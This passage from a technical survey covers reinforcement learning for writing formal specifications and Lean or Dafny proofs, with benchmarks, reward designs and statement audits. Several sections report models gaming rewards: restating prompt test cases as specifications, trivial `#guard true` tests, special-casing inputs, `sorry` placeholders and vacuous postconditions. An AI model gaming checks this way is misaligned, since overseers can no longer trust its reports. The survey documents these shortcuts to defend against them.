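The reward scale deliberately drops in the middle. If a specification that merely contained an algorithm earned 0.3, GRPO would encourage it in groups where no attempt passed every stage. Replaying the training data showed that GRPO discouraged such specifications in every group when they earned 0.1. In 37 per cent of the larger model's specification-writing groups, no attempt passed every stage, but the intermediate values still produced different rewards within 87.9 per cent of those groups.

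Other rules block particular shortcuts. A model could include tests such as `#guard true`, which pass without testing anything, so only tests that use the model's own definitions count toward the required number. A model earns 0 if it special-cases the test inputs or excludes a test value from the valid inputs. Constructs that avoid a proof, such as `sorry` or a new axiom, count as a failure to compile, except for the `sorry` that stands in for the theorem's proof.

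On 300 test problems, the nine-billion-parameter model's first attempts passed 0.2 per cent of the time before training, 10.1 per cent after imitation training, and 58.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 65.7 per cent, compared with 57.7 for Claude Opus 5. The judges that helped set the reward also helped score these results, so the models could have improved partly by learning what the judges accept. Verina, a benchmark of 189 problems with specifications written by experts, is a more independent test. Without test cases in the prompt, the larger model improved from 7.2 to 84.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 scored 77.8.

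Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model with part of the reward missing. The table compares one run of each version after a similar amount of training.

| Reward | Training problems used | Success on the 300 problems (%) | Success on Verina without test cases in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| Tests and judges | 4,162 | 34.9 | 67.3 |
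| Judges only | 4,111 | 24.3 | 65.1 |
| Tests only | 4,556 | 20.0 | 52.0 |

When the reward used only the tests, the model learned to restate the test cases from the prompt as its specification. Near the end of the run, 84.7 per cent of its specifications passed the reward's checks in training, but its success rate on the 300 problems had fallen from a peak of 35.8 per cent to 20.0 per cent. On Verina, it scored 88.4 per cent with test cases in the prompt and 52.0 per cent without them.

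On Verina, the version with only judges did almost as well as the full reward. Success at writing programs, however, depended heavily on running the tests. At the same stage, the success rate was 34.4 per cent without them and 65.0 per cent with them. A judge can compare a specification with the description fairly directly, but can't reliably tell what a program does by reading it.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 specifications that the automatic checks had accepted and found 90 correct. The other ten were wrong only because they omitted restrictions on the input, such as a limit on the size of a number. Such an omission makes a specification too strict rather than too weak, because a program must then handle inputs that the problem excludes. The reviewers found no errors in the postconditions, though the sample is small.

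Two versions of a postcondition can be proved to agree and still both be wrong, because they can contain the same misunderstanding. One of the researchers reviewed the reference solutions for the 300 test problems and found nine with a wrong specification for which the theorem had already been proved. Proof attempts revealed two errors that the reviewer had missed. In one, the clause `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B` looked right, but Lean parsed it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, which made the specification reject every output.

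### What stands in for the user's intention

Each remedy compares the specification with something else meant to express what the user wants, and an error in that second source can affect the reward.

| Remedy | What it relies on | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's filter | One language model's reading of the description | Weak specifications that the model rates as faithful |
| *Re:Form* | A specification written by Claude | Any wrong result that the reference also permits |
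| SpecRL | The existing program | The program's own bugs, and wrong results that no test covers |
| AUXSPEC | Outputs of known solutions, and judges' readings of the description | Misunderstandings that the judges share and the tests don't reveal |

AUXSPEC provides the most credible measure of what the user meant, because its tests and judges make different kinds of mistakes. The tests come from programming websites, where each problem has a solution that many people have already used. A company that wants a specification for new software has no such solution, and might not need the specification if it did.

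The trained models can still write specifications for new problems, since they need the reference only during training. But the user then has no reference to check the result against, and the larger AUXSPEC model fails on about a third of its first attempts even on familiar kinds of problems. A language-model judge can compare the specification with the description instead. The run with only judges suggests that this is worth doing, although the model in that run had first learned to imitate specifications that had passed tests.

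Some checks need neither a reference nor a judge. A verifier can look for an input that satisfies all the preconditions, which would show that they don't contradict each other. It can also try to prove that the specification permits at most one result for each input. The specification of `Find` passes this second check, while `ensures result >= 0` fails because it permits both 0 and 1. However, the check would also reject a legitimate specification that allows several answers, such as one that accepts any shortest route between two cities. It would also accept a specification that requires the last position of x when the user wanted the first.

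## Training theorem provers against a proof checker

Much of the work on model-written specifications went into checking whether they matched what someone intended. A model learning to prove theorems doesn't have to answer that question. It receives a formal statement in Lean and has to find a proof that Lean accepts. It can't weaken the statement, and an accepted proof solves the exercise completely, whether or not the theorem is useful.

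The verdict is also more reliable than most of the rewards discussed so far. The checker accepts an invalid proof only if the proof uses a feature such as `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, or if the software has a bug. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that a common interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every proof as a standalone file. Valid proofs are rejected mostly because the check runs out of time.

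The third advantage is that a language model can produce problems in bulk by translating them from ordinary language. Many translations are wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still a definite mathematical claim that a prover can practise on. If the claim is false, the prover can try to prove its negation. But bad translations waste effort. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people checked a sample of the unsolved problems in an older training set, they found that over 80 per cent were mistranslated.

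### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used all three advantages on a very large scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini translated about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each problem. The model's first translation was right for only 60 per cent of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

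The prover is a three-billion-parameter network. It reads the current state of a proof, meaning the known facts and the remaining goals, and suggests tactics, the commands that transform a goal. It also estimates how many tactics the proof still needs. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics.

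AlphaProof searches for a proof by building a tree of possible tactics. Lean runs each suggestion immediately, and the search discards those that fail. To decide which tactic a to explore from state s, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is γ^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is a constant below 1, so Q is higher when d is smaller. The second term favors tactics to which the network assigns a high probability (π) and which the search has rarely visited (N). The quantities c and τ control how widely the search explores.

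The prover receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favors short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the prover has to prove every part, but only the longest branch counts toward the score. Two branches of three and five tactics therefore score −5, while two branches of four score −4. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule instead of adding up the branches because it encourages the prover to divide a problem evenly.

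As in expert iteration, the prover learns only from its successes, training on the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, mixed with some steps from Mathlib. A scheduling program gives new problems and those the prover solves only sometimes priority over those it always or never solves. The program also allows a longer search after a failure. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), and translating the problems took another 100,000.

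For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after receiving the problem statement. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate lemmas. A copy of the prover then runs the same training loop on the variants and the original problem together. No one has to determine beforehand which variants are true, because Lean checks every proof and disproof.

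The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training. One has 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and the other has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Average compute per problem | IMO problems (%) | Putnam problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
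| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants solved many more problems, but it also used far more compute. Extending search from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied compute by 360 and added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems. Moving from 12 hours of search to 500 days of training multiplied compute by a further 1,000 and added 14.6 points. If search had kept improving at the same rate per doubling of compute, it would have added about 12 points without any extra training. The gains from search might have levelled off before then, so training on variants may still be the better use of compute, but these figures don't show by how much.

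For the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the formal problem statements by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these. AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98 per cent for the second, but only 7 per cent for the sixth. It then proved all three, after training on variants of each problem for two to three days. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

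### Provers that write whole proofs or lemmas

AlphaProof's network generates one tactic at a time, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 reasons at length and then writes a whole proof. If Lean rejects the proof, Goedel-Prover-V2 uses the error messages to revise it. Lin and colleagues released open versions of the model with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues also created training problems of suitable difficulty. When the model failed to prove a theorem, they used a Lean command to extract the goals its attempt left unproved, and added them and their negations to the training set. A general language model wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. After several rounds of training the model to imitate accepted proofs, they used a variant of GRPO only on problems that the model solved at least once but no more than 75 per cent of the time.

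The larger model solved 88.1 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, within 32 attempts. Two rounds of revision raised this to 90.4 per cent. On PutnamBench, the collection of Putnam problems that AlphaProof's test set came from, revision raised the number solved from 43 to 57 out of 644. When Lin and colleagues let the model revise without showing it the error messages, it did significantly worse, so the gain didn't come only from having another try. Tan's Dafny model, by contrast, hardly ever recovered from a failed first attempt. One difference is that Lin and colleagues trained their model on examples of corrections.

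In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the Chinese company ByteDance that works as an agent and submits one lemma at a time, rather than a single tactic or a whole proof. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it so the model can reuse it. The model can also search Mathlib and run Python. It receives a reward of +1 if it completes the proof and −1 otherwise.

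Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of training attempts that succeeded rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent, and the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. Chen and colleagues had removed the problems that the starting model could not prove, so the 90 per cent applies only to problems it could already prove at least some of the time. But the success rate also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems that they used to monitor progress.

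For difficult theorems, a second model turns a proof in ordinary language into a sketch, which is a list of lemmas with a Lean proof that they imply the theorem. Lean's check alone would be a poor reward because the lemmas are still unproved. A sketch would pass even if one of its lemmas were false or its only lemma repeated the theorem. The reward therefore requires at least three lemmas, and language models check whether each one is true and whether the sketch makes the problem easier. Researchers used the same remedy for blank web apps and unfaithful translations.

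The full system solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (88 per cent). The trained prover without the sketches solved 359, though with less compute, so much of the result depends on the informal proofs and how the system divides up the work. The previous version had solved 331 with a procedure that used more compute.

### Does training find new proofs or repeat likely ones?

A model can solve more problems on its first attempt without becoming able to solve new ones, since it may just be producing more often the proofs it would already have found after enough tries. Lean can pick out one valid proof among hundreds of attempts, so users of a prover also care about how many problems it can solve within that many attempts.

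In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter prover on about 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per problem. Its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with several hundred attempts the original solved more problems.

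If a prover solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose training raises p by a fifth. With 512 attempts, the chance of solving a problem with p = 1/2 is practically 1 before and after training, but for a problem with p = 1/512 it rises from 63 to 70 per cent. An increase in success over N attempts therefore has to come largely from problems where p is near 1/N.

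He and colleagues then looked at the correct proofs the model had written for 800 training problems. They ranked the proofs by their probability under the original model and checked whether training had made each one more probable. It usually had for the most probable proofs and almost never had for the least probable. GRPO's formula doesn't favor probable proofs, since it gives a rare correct proof the same advantage as a common one. He and colleagues suspect the procedure that applies the updates causes the difference.

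Their remedy pays more for rare proofs. A correct attempt earns

r = 1 − 0.25 (G − k)/G,

where G is the number of attempts and k is the attempt's rank, counting from the most probable. With 32 attempts, the most probable one earns about 0.76 if it is correct and the least probable earns 1. Wrong attempts still earn 0. On an easy problem, this can even discourage a correct proof. If 31 of the 32 attempts succeed, the mean reward is about 0.85, so the likeliest proofs have a negative advantage.

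A second remedy is to make two or three updates from each batch of attempts instead of one. GRPO limits how far a batch can change the probability of any one attempt. Once the likely proofs reach the limit, the later updates can only affect the others. This slows training, as each additional pass over a batch took about 70 seconds.

With no training, the model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training problems within 32 attempts. A model trained with ordinary GRPO as it worked through them solved 7,860, and one trained with both remedies solved 8,065. The model with both remedies also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

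The remedy looks less impressive when compared with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with GRPO. Within 128 attempts, the new model solved 88.8 per cent of the held-out theorems and the earlier one 87.5 per cent. On miniF2F, the new model was slightly behind, with 50.6 per cent compared with 51.2. The starting model had scored 83.1 and 49.2 per cent on the same two tests, so GRPO can help even when a model has many attempts.

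Lin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Goedel-Prover-V2. Late in training, success at the first attempt rose while success within 32 attempts declined. They averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from, which restored some of the variety in the proofs.

AlphaProof provides the best evidence that training can do more than this. Its final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more search. One likely reason is that AlphaProof searched longer after each failure, so it could find proofs to which the network assigned a low probability and then learn from them. A model that makes only 32 attempts at a problem will rarely find such a proof. AlphaProof also trained on thousands of times as many problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that models which reason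 at length before answering may behave differently from theirs.

### Rewarding individual steps

A binary reward gives a proof the same score whether it fails at the first tactic or the last. Lean reports where each error occurs, so its output could be used to compute a more detailed reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) added such a reward to GRPO.

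Every tactic in a completed proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun give the later tactics the larger penalty even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them to continue a proof that already contained an error.

The method subtracts the group's pass rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. GRPO gives every token in a failed proof an advantage of −0.58. At a tactic's first token, the total becomes −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88 before the error and −0.58 − 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.93 from the error onwards. The method therefore discourages the sound steps of a failed proof almost as strongly as the mistake.

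That caution is partly justified, because a tactic can run without an error and still leave a goal that can't be proved. Lean's `exfalso`, for example, replaces any goal with the goal of deriving a contradiction. This step is always legal, but the new goal is impossible to prove if the known facts are consistent.

The gains were small. One seven-billion-parameter prover solved 56.7 per cent of miniF2F problems within 64 attempts before training, 57.9 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 59.2 per cent after training with the step rewards. The last difference is about three problems out of 244. On ProofNet, the set of undergraduate theorems, the rate stayed at about 19 per cent in all three cases. For a second model, the step rewards improved on GRPO by 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

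Removing the first-error rule lowered the first model's miniF2F result from 59.2 to 58.2 per cent. Giving all tactics in a failed proof the same score lowered the result only to 58.7 per cent, and with 32 attempts that version did slightly better than the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting extra weight on the choice of tactic rather than from Lean's information about where the proof failed.

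### General-purpose models in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models had overtaken these specialized provers. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected several such models to Lean through a simple program. The model edits a proof file and can search Mathlib, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. When the model submits a proof, a separate tool checks it against the original statement. If the tool rejects the proof, the model summarizes its findings and continues until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit.

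The PutnamBench results below come from slightly different versions of the collection, and the budgets aren't directly comparable.

| System | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% of the 189 held-out problems |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 184 attempts | 86 of 644 (13%) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on one GPU | 580 of 660 (88%) |
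| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.08 on average | 598 of 672 (89%) |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | One run | 670 of 672 (99.7%) |

Moalla and colleagues consider only 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems solvable, while *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems that had reported solving all 672 on the public leaderboard by the end of September. On either count, PutnamBench no longer separates the best systems, but FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, still does. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33 of them, h1 with the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. The last combination also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

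A model may have seen solutions to old competition problems during training, but this can't explain proofs of open conjectures. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 formal statements that a public collection listed as open, and it settled eight. One was a recurrence for a sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and another was the existence of a highly entangled quantum state. The system also disproved several statements that mistranslated the intended conjecture.

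Small, search-based provers still have value. Kripner and Straka built one, modelled on AlphaProof, that solved 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. They note that nobody has yet established whether a small model with search can compete with a large general model given the same compute.

### Lean training and mathematical ability

Moalla and colleagues obtained the eight new theorems using finished models from OpenAI and other developers, without changing the models' parameters. The models could have learned to write Lean from formal rewards during their development, from ordinary text and code, or from general training in mathematics. The scores would look the same in each case, so the theorems can't be credited to training against Lean.

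There are some signs that skill in informal mathematics helps with formal proof. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses a separate model to write proofs in ordinary language before it divides them into lemmas. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, including one for which an earlier system had needed a specially designed multi-agent procedure.

All the scores above are for formal proofs, so testing whether Lean training improves informal reasoning would require a different kind of experiment. AlphaProof's network couldn't be tested this way because it outputs only tactics. Seed-Prover 1.5 is a better candidate because it reasons in ordinary language between calls to Lean, and the reward changes the probability of that reasoning along with the code. But some of what it learned is specific to Lean. Later versions searched Mathlib less often while solving more problems, and Chen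 and colleagues believe that the model had absorbed knowledge from its earlier searches. Knowing the name of a Mathlib theorem, which saves time in Lean, doesn't help with a proof on paper.

A fair test would train two copies of one general model on the same problems, using Lean to reward one and a judge of written proofs to reward the other. Mathematicians who didn't know which model wrote each proof could then grade both models' written proofs on new problems.

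## Experiments that use a checker without training

Moalla and colleagues settled open conjectures with already trained models, using a program that returned Lean's errors after every edit. Researchers have built similar programs for verified software. The designs differ mainly in whether the checker runs after a whole attempt, after each part of a proof, or before every token.

### Sampling and repair

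The simplest design samples whole attempts until one passes, which works poorly when success is rare. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests its steps in Lean before submitting a proof. In its first run, the agent proved 89.4 per cent of the theorems in Verina, the set of 189 Lean problems, and after restarting from saved work it had proved all but one. In earlier evaluations, general-purpose models and theorem provers had proved at most 24.3 per cent, and a prover trained for verified code had reached 68.8 per cent. The models also differed, so testing steps in Lean may not explain the whole gap.

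In a repair loop, an agent reads the errors and tries again. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), also published as *DafnyProver*, describes one for Dafny. One language model writes a complete file. Software checks the file for missing specification clauses and known escape hatches, then runs the verifier. A second language model looks for cheats that these checks would miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. After a rejection, the first model receives its last attempt, the feedback and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts. It gets up to 20 attempts.

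On DafnyBench's annotation repair tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5 per cent in one attempt and 92.7 per cent with the loop. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. For a harder test, Breen and colleagues turned 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications, and the model had to write both the program and the proof. GPT-5.5 verified 11.6 per cent in one attempt and 56.4 per cent with the loop. On the 50 hardest problems, the figures were 4 and 28 per cent. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from the error messages and how much from having 20 attempts instead of one.

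Models helped draft these specifications, and weak specifications could have inflated the results. A language-model judge found 14 that did not match the original problem, including one that let a program choose the same object twice. Breen and colleagues corrected them. They also tried programs that return a constant or an empty result on 234 of the problems, and none passed verification. Tan's cowbell program, which always returned zero, would have failed this test.

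Models can solve many more tasks when they are allowed more attempts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), the source of Tan's training tasks, defines vericoding as generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. It reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent under the original procedure, in which the model answered without reasoning first and started afresh each round. When it could reason, continue the same conversation and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls and 95.0 per cent within 50.

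Those extra 40 calls only doubled the average number of tokens per task, from 26,000 to 52,000, because most tasks finished early. GPT-5.4's progress was uneven on one hard group of 62 tasks. It had solved 20 after 20 calls and 42 after 30, possibly because it often kept to its first strategy for a long time before trying another. Weaker models gained less from the extra calls, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rising from 14.2 to 24.6 per cent.

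### Splitting a proof into subgoals

Tan built a Lean system for proofs that a model can't write in one piece. The system first tries to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, a model writes a sketch, as in Seed-Prover 1.5, and each unproved lemma becomes a separate task, which the system may split again. The system then puts the finished proofs back into the sketch and has Lean check the whole file, since parts that pass separately can still fail together. For example, it proved that a program joins two arrays correctly by proving separately that the result has the right length, that its first part matches the first array and that the rest matches the second.

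Tan compared several designs on 26 tasks, chosen because an earlier run had failed to solve them. Every design used the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Design | Tasks solved | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with up to five repairs | 12 (46.2%) | 159 | $18.85 |
| One level of splitting, little repair | 7 (26.9%) | 4,204 | $57.59 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 (53.8%) | 4,945 | $97.58 |
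| Repeated splitting, with repair and search tools | 17 (65.4%) | 3,194 | $43.51 |
| Repeated splitting, with a model that revises failed proofs | 18 (69.2%) | 3,231 | $132.69 |

Splitting without much repair did worse than direct proof. The best design solved six more tasks than direct proof, at about $19 per extra task, but made 20 times as many model calls. Tan didn't give direct repair the same budget, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that more calls alone might have closed much of the gap.

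When given search and diagnostic tools, the direct method solved 6 tasks instead of 12, and 109 of 187 Verina tasks instead of 117. Tan concludes that tools help only when the system also controls when to use them. However, the Verina run with tools made 435 model calls, compared with 945 without them, so the method may have scored lower there because it tried fewer proofs. On 42 Verina tasks that the simpler methods had left unsolved, splitting solved 7 and cost $298.89, or about $43 per solved task.

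Planning can make a proof easier before it is split into parts. In *P³* (2026), an ordinary agent using Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8 per cent of Verina tasks. Planning the program in advance raised this to 69.8 per cent, and planning the program and proof together raised it to 74.6 per cent.

Whole projects remain harder than single functions. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects. The best agent met over 80 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. It often failed to find facts that several proofs could share, or to keep the project compiling. Tan also tried 30 tasks from a cryptography library. Direct repair solved three tasks without tools and five with them, and an unfinished run of the splitting system had solved two.

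### Checking types before each token

In type-constrained decoding, software checks, for each token a model proposes, whether the program so far could still be completed without a type error. If not, the model has to choose another token. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a small model translating Python into TypeScript. The model tried to call `split` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript doesn't. The constraint prevented it from closing the brackets, so it supplied a space as the argument.

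Across six models, this method cut compile errors by more than half. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, success on unit tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5 per cent on average. For example, Qwen2.5 32B improved from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent on HumanEval. Generation took 39 per cent longer on one benchmark and 52 per cent longer on the other.

The researchers had applied the constraints only to programs that first failed to compile. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same software to every program and got the opposite result. Qwen2.5 32B passed the HumanEval tests 72.3 per cent of the time with constraints and 82.3 per cent without them. The software supports only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid programs, such as those that call a function before defining it. The model then has to continue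 with tokens it would rarely choose, and sometimes writes nonsense until it reaches the time or length limit. But only 3.5 per cent of Qwen's constrained programs reached a limit, so most of the ten-point loss must have come from programs that finished and failed the tests.

Constraints helped when they allowed every valid program. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with syntax rules, which are easier to cover completely than type rules. Success on the tests rose by 2.5 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 per cent for a two-billion-parameter one. When constraints are incomplete, it is safer to let the model write freely and apply them only if the program doesn't compile.

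### Writing code, specifications and proofs

A model that writes verified software from a description needs three abilities. It has to write a program, write a specification that says what the user wants, and prove that the program meets the specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VERINA*, designed the Verina benchmark to measure these separately. Their best model was OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which was much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. Later results are very different:

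| Ability | o3, one try (%) | Later results on Verina |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | 72.6 | 96.3% for GPT-5.4, which had the specification and also had to write a proof |
| Writing the specification | 52.3 | 77.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 84.5% for the larger AUXSPEC model |
| Proving that they match | 4.9 | 188 of 189 for Eureka, which had the program and specification |

The later systems worked under different conditions from o3. GPT-5.4 could make up to 50 calls, and Eureka could check its work in Lean without limit. Even so, proof has clearly gone from the weakest ability to the strongest. Eureka is a public service that runs an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no special training for proofs. It showed that the one remaining Verina theorem was false as written because it lacked a precondition. Verina tasks cost under six cents each on average at commercial prices, including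 failed attempts. Eureka also solved all 77 problems in AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms, for which it had to write the programs as well as the proofs.

Specifications are harder to score because correct ones can look different from each other. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a reference, accepted only 81.3 per cent on the error-free part of the benchmark.

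Separate scores can also hide problems that arise when a model has to work from its own specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Four models each wrote a specification from a description and then a program to meet it. On average, 71 per cent of the programs verified, but about 44 per cent both verified and had a specification that covered every requirement. Nearly four in ten verified programs came with an incomplete specification, although the automatic scoring may have failed to recognise some valid specifications.

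A repair loop doesn't fix this, because it changes the program but not the specification. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100. The number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

Asking for a more thorough specification can result in fewer verified programs. When Qian and colleagues had Kimi-K2.7-Code list the requirements before formalizing them, its Rust specifications covered 76 per cent of the requirements instead of 70. But the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60, and the number with both a proof and a complete specification fell from 57 to 43. Across all models and languages, the extra step brought only a small gain. Adding a repair loop as well raised the share that passed both checks to 49.1 per cent.

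### Does asking for verified code produce better code?

A user could ask for ordinary code instead of a proof and spend the rest of the budget on testing and revising it. Comparing the two approaches fairly requires tests that neither has used. The closest available comparison is *VCG*, Emergence AI's account of its own product. In VCG, language models write a specification, a Dafny program and a proof, and Dafny's compiler translates the verified program into Python. If verification fails, VCG supplies ordinary Python and labels it unverified.

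VCG's programs passed hidden tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than Python that the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote in a single call, even though VCG had a larger budget. This was true even on HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval and so should catch more rare errors.

Emergence AI attributes the failures mainly to specifications that don't match what was requested. Before the final version, an audit found that about 27 per cent of the accepted components had postconditions that didn't refer to anything in the specification, so their proofs established almost nothing. The company then added a check that rejects such proofs. Its breakdown of failures on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, suggests other causes too. Only about 3 per cent of all samples gave a wrong answer, while 12 per cent crashed and 10 per cent ran out of time. In another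 8 per cent, either the test software crashed or VCG produced no program to test. Specifications that excluded valid inputs may have caused some crashes, but a misread request is less likely to explain the timeouts.

Claude may also have seen some of the problems during training, which would help it more in ordinary Python. On hard LiveCodeBench problems published after mid-2024, the gap narrowed by 9.4 points.

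Speed was an even bigger problem for the programs that AxDafny verified. Breen and colleagues translated them into Python and ran the original competition tests. Of 75 verified programs for easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of 52 for medium problems, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer, but a program that times out may never produce an answer to check.

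The specifications set no limit on running time, so a model could choose a slow method that was easy to prove correct. Dafny's sets and maps can also run slowly after translation. GPT-5.2 solved 90.1 per cent of easy problems on the ordinary competition leaderboard, compared with AxDafny's 32 out of 100, though the models and the exact problems differed.

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) found a smaller loss with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 77 per cent of 164 HumanEval tasks when it worked through Dafny and 86 per cent when it wrote Python directly. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to how little Dafny code models have to learn from. It estimates that using direct Python for the 20 tasks on which the Dafny system produced no solution would raise the system's score to about 88 per cent. But those tasks may be harder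 than average, and if direct Python solved fewer than 14 of them, the combined approach would no longer beat direct Python alone.

None of these experiments shows that requesting verified code produces better code for the same money. The SWE-Proof results were more favorable, but its specifications came from an agent that had seen the developers' solution. The missing experiment would give one model equal budgets for writing verified code and ordinary code, let it test and revise the ordinary code, and run both versions on hidden tests of correctness and speed.

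Much of the loss in speed may come from writing programs in Dafny and translating them, which isn't necessary if a verifier works on an ordinary language. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. At that price, a user could first obtain fast Rust code that passes tests and then pay for a proof about that code. The paper leaves open how far its results apply to customers' software, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

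## Audits of whether formal statements say what was meant

When a proof costs about a dollar, the bigger risk is that it proves the wrong statement. Auditors look for such mistakes by comparing formal statements with the problems they are supposed to express. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score theorem provers. Because several versions are in circulation, the audit covered 13 sets with 10,318 problems in all. Their software reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate that Lean can check.

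### Default values and impossible hypotheses

Many of the findings come from a convention in Lean's library. Every function has to return a value for every input, so the library supplies default values where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0 because there are no negative values. A statement that uses one of these defaults still compiles, but it may not mean what its author intended.

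The software searches each statement for operations that can trigger a default. When it finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for example, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses using some of Lean's automatic tactics, and reports the subtraction only if they fail. Other checks try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses or search small values for a counterexample.

One problem in FormalMath, the largest of the five collections, shows what a default can do. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. This is true because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, which also takes the value 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever 4b is larger than b²:

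| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
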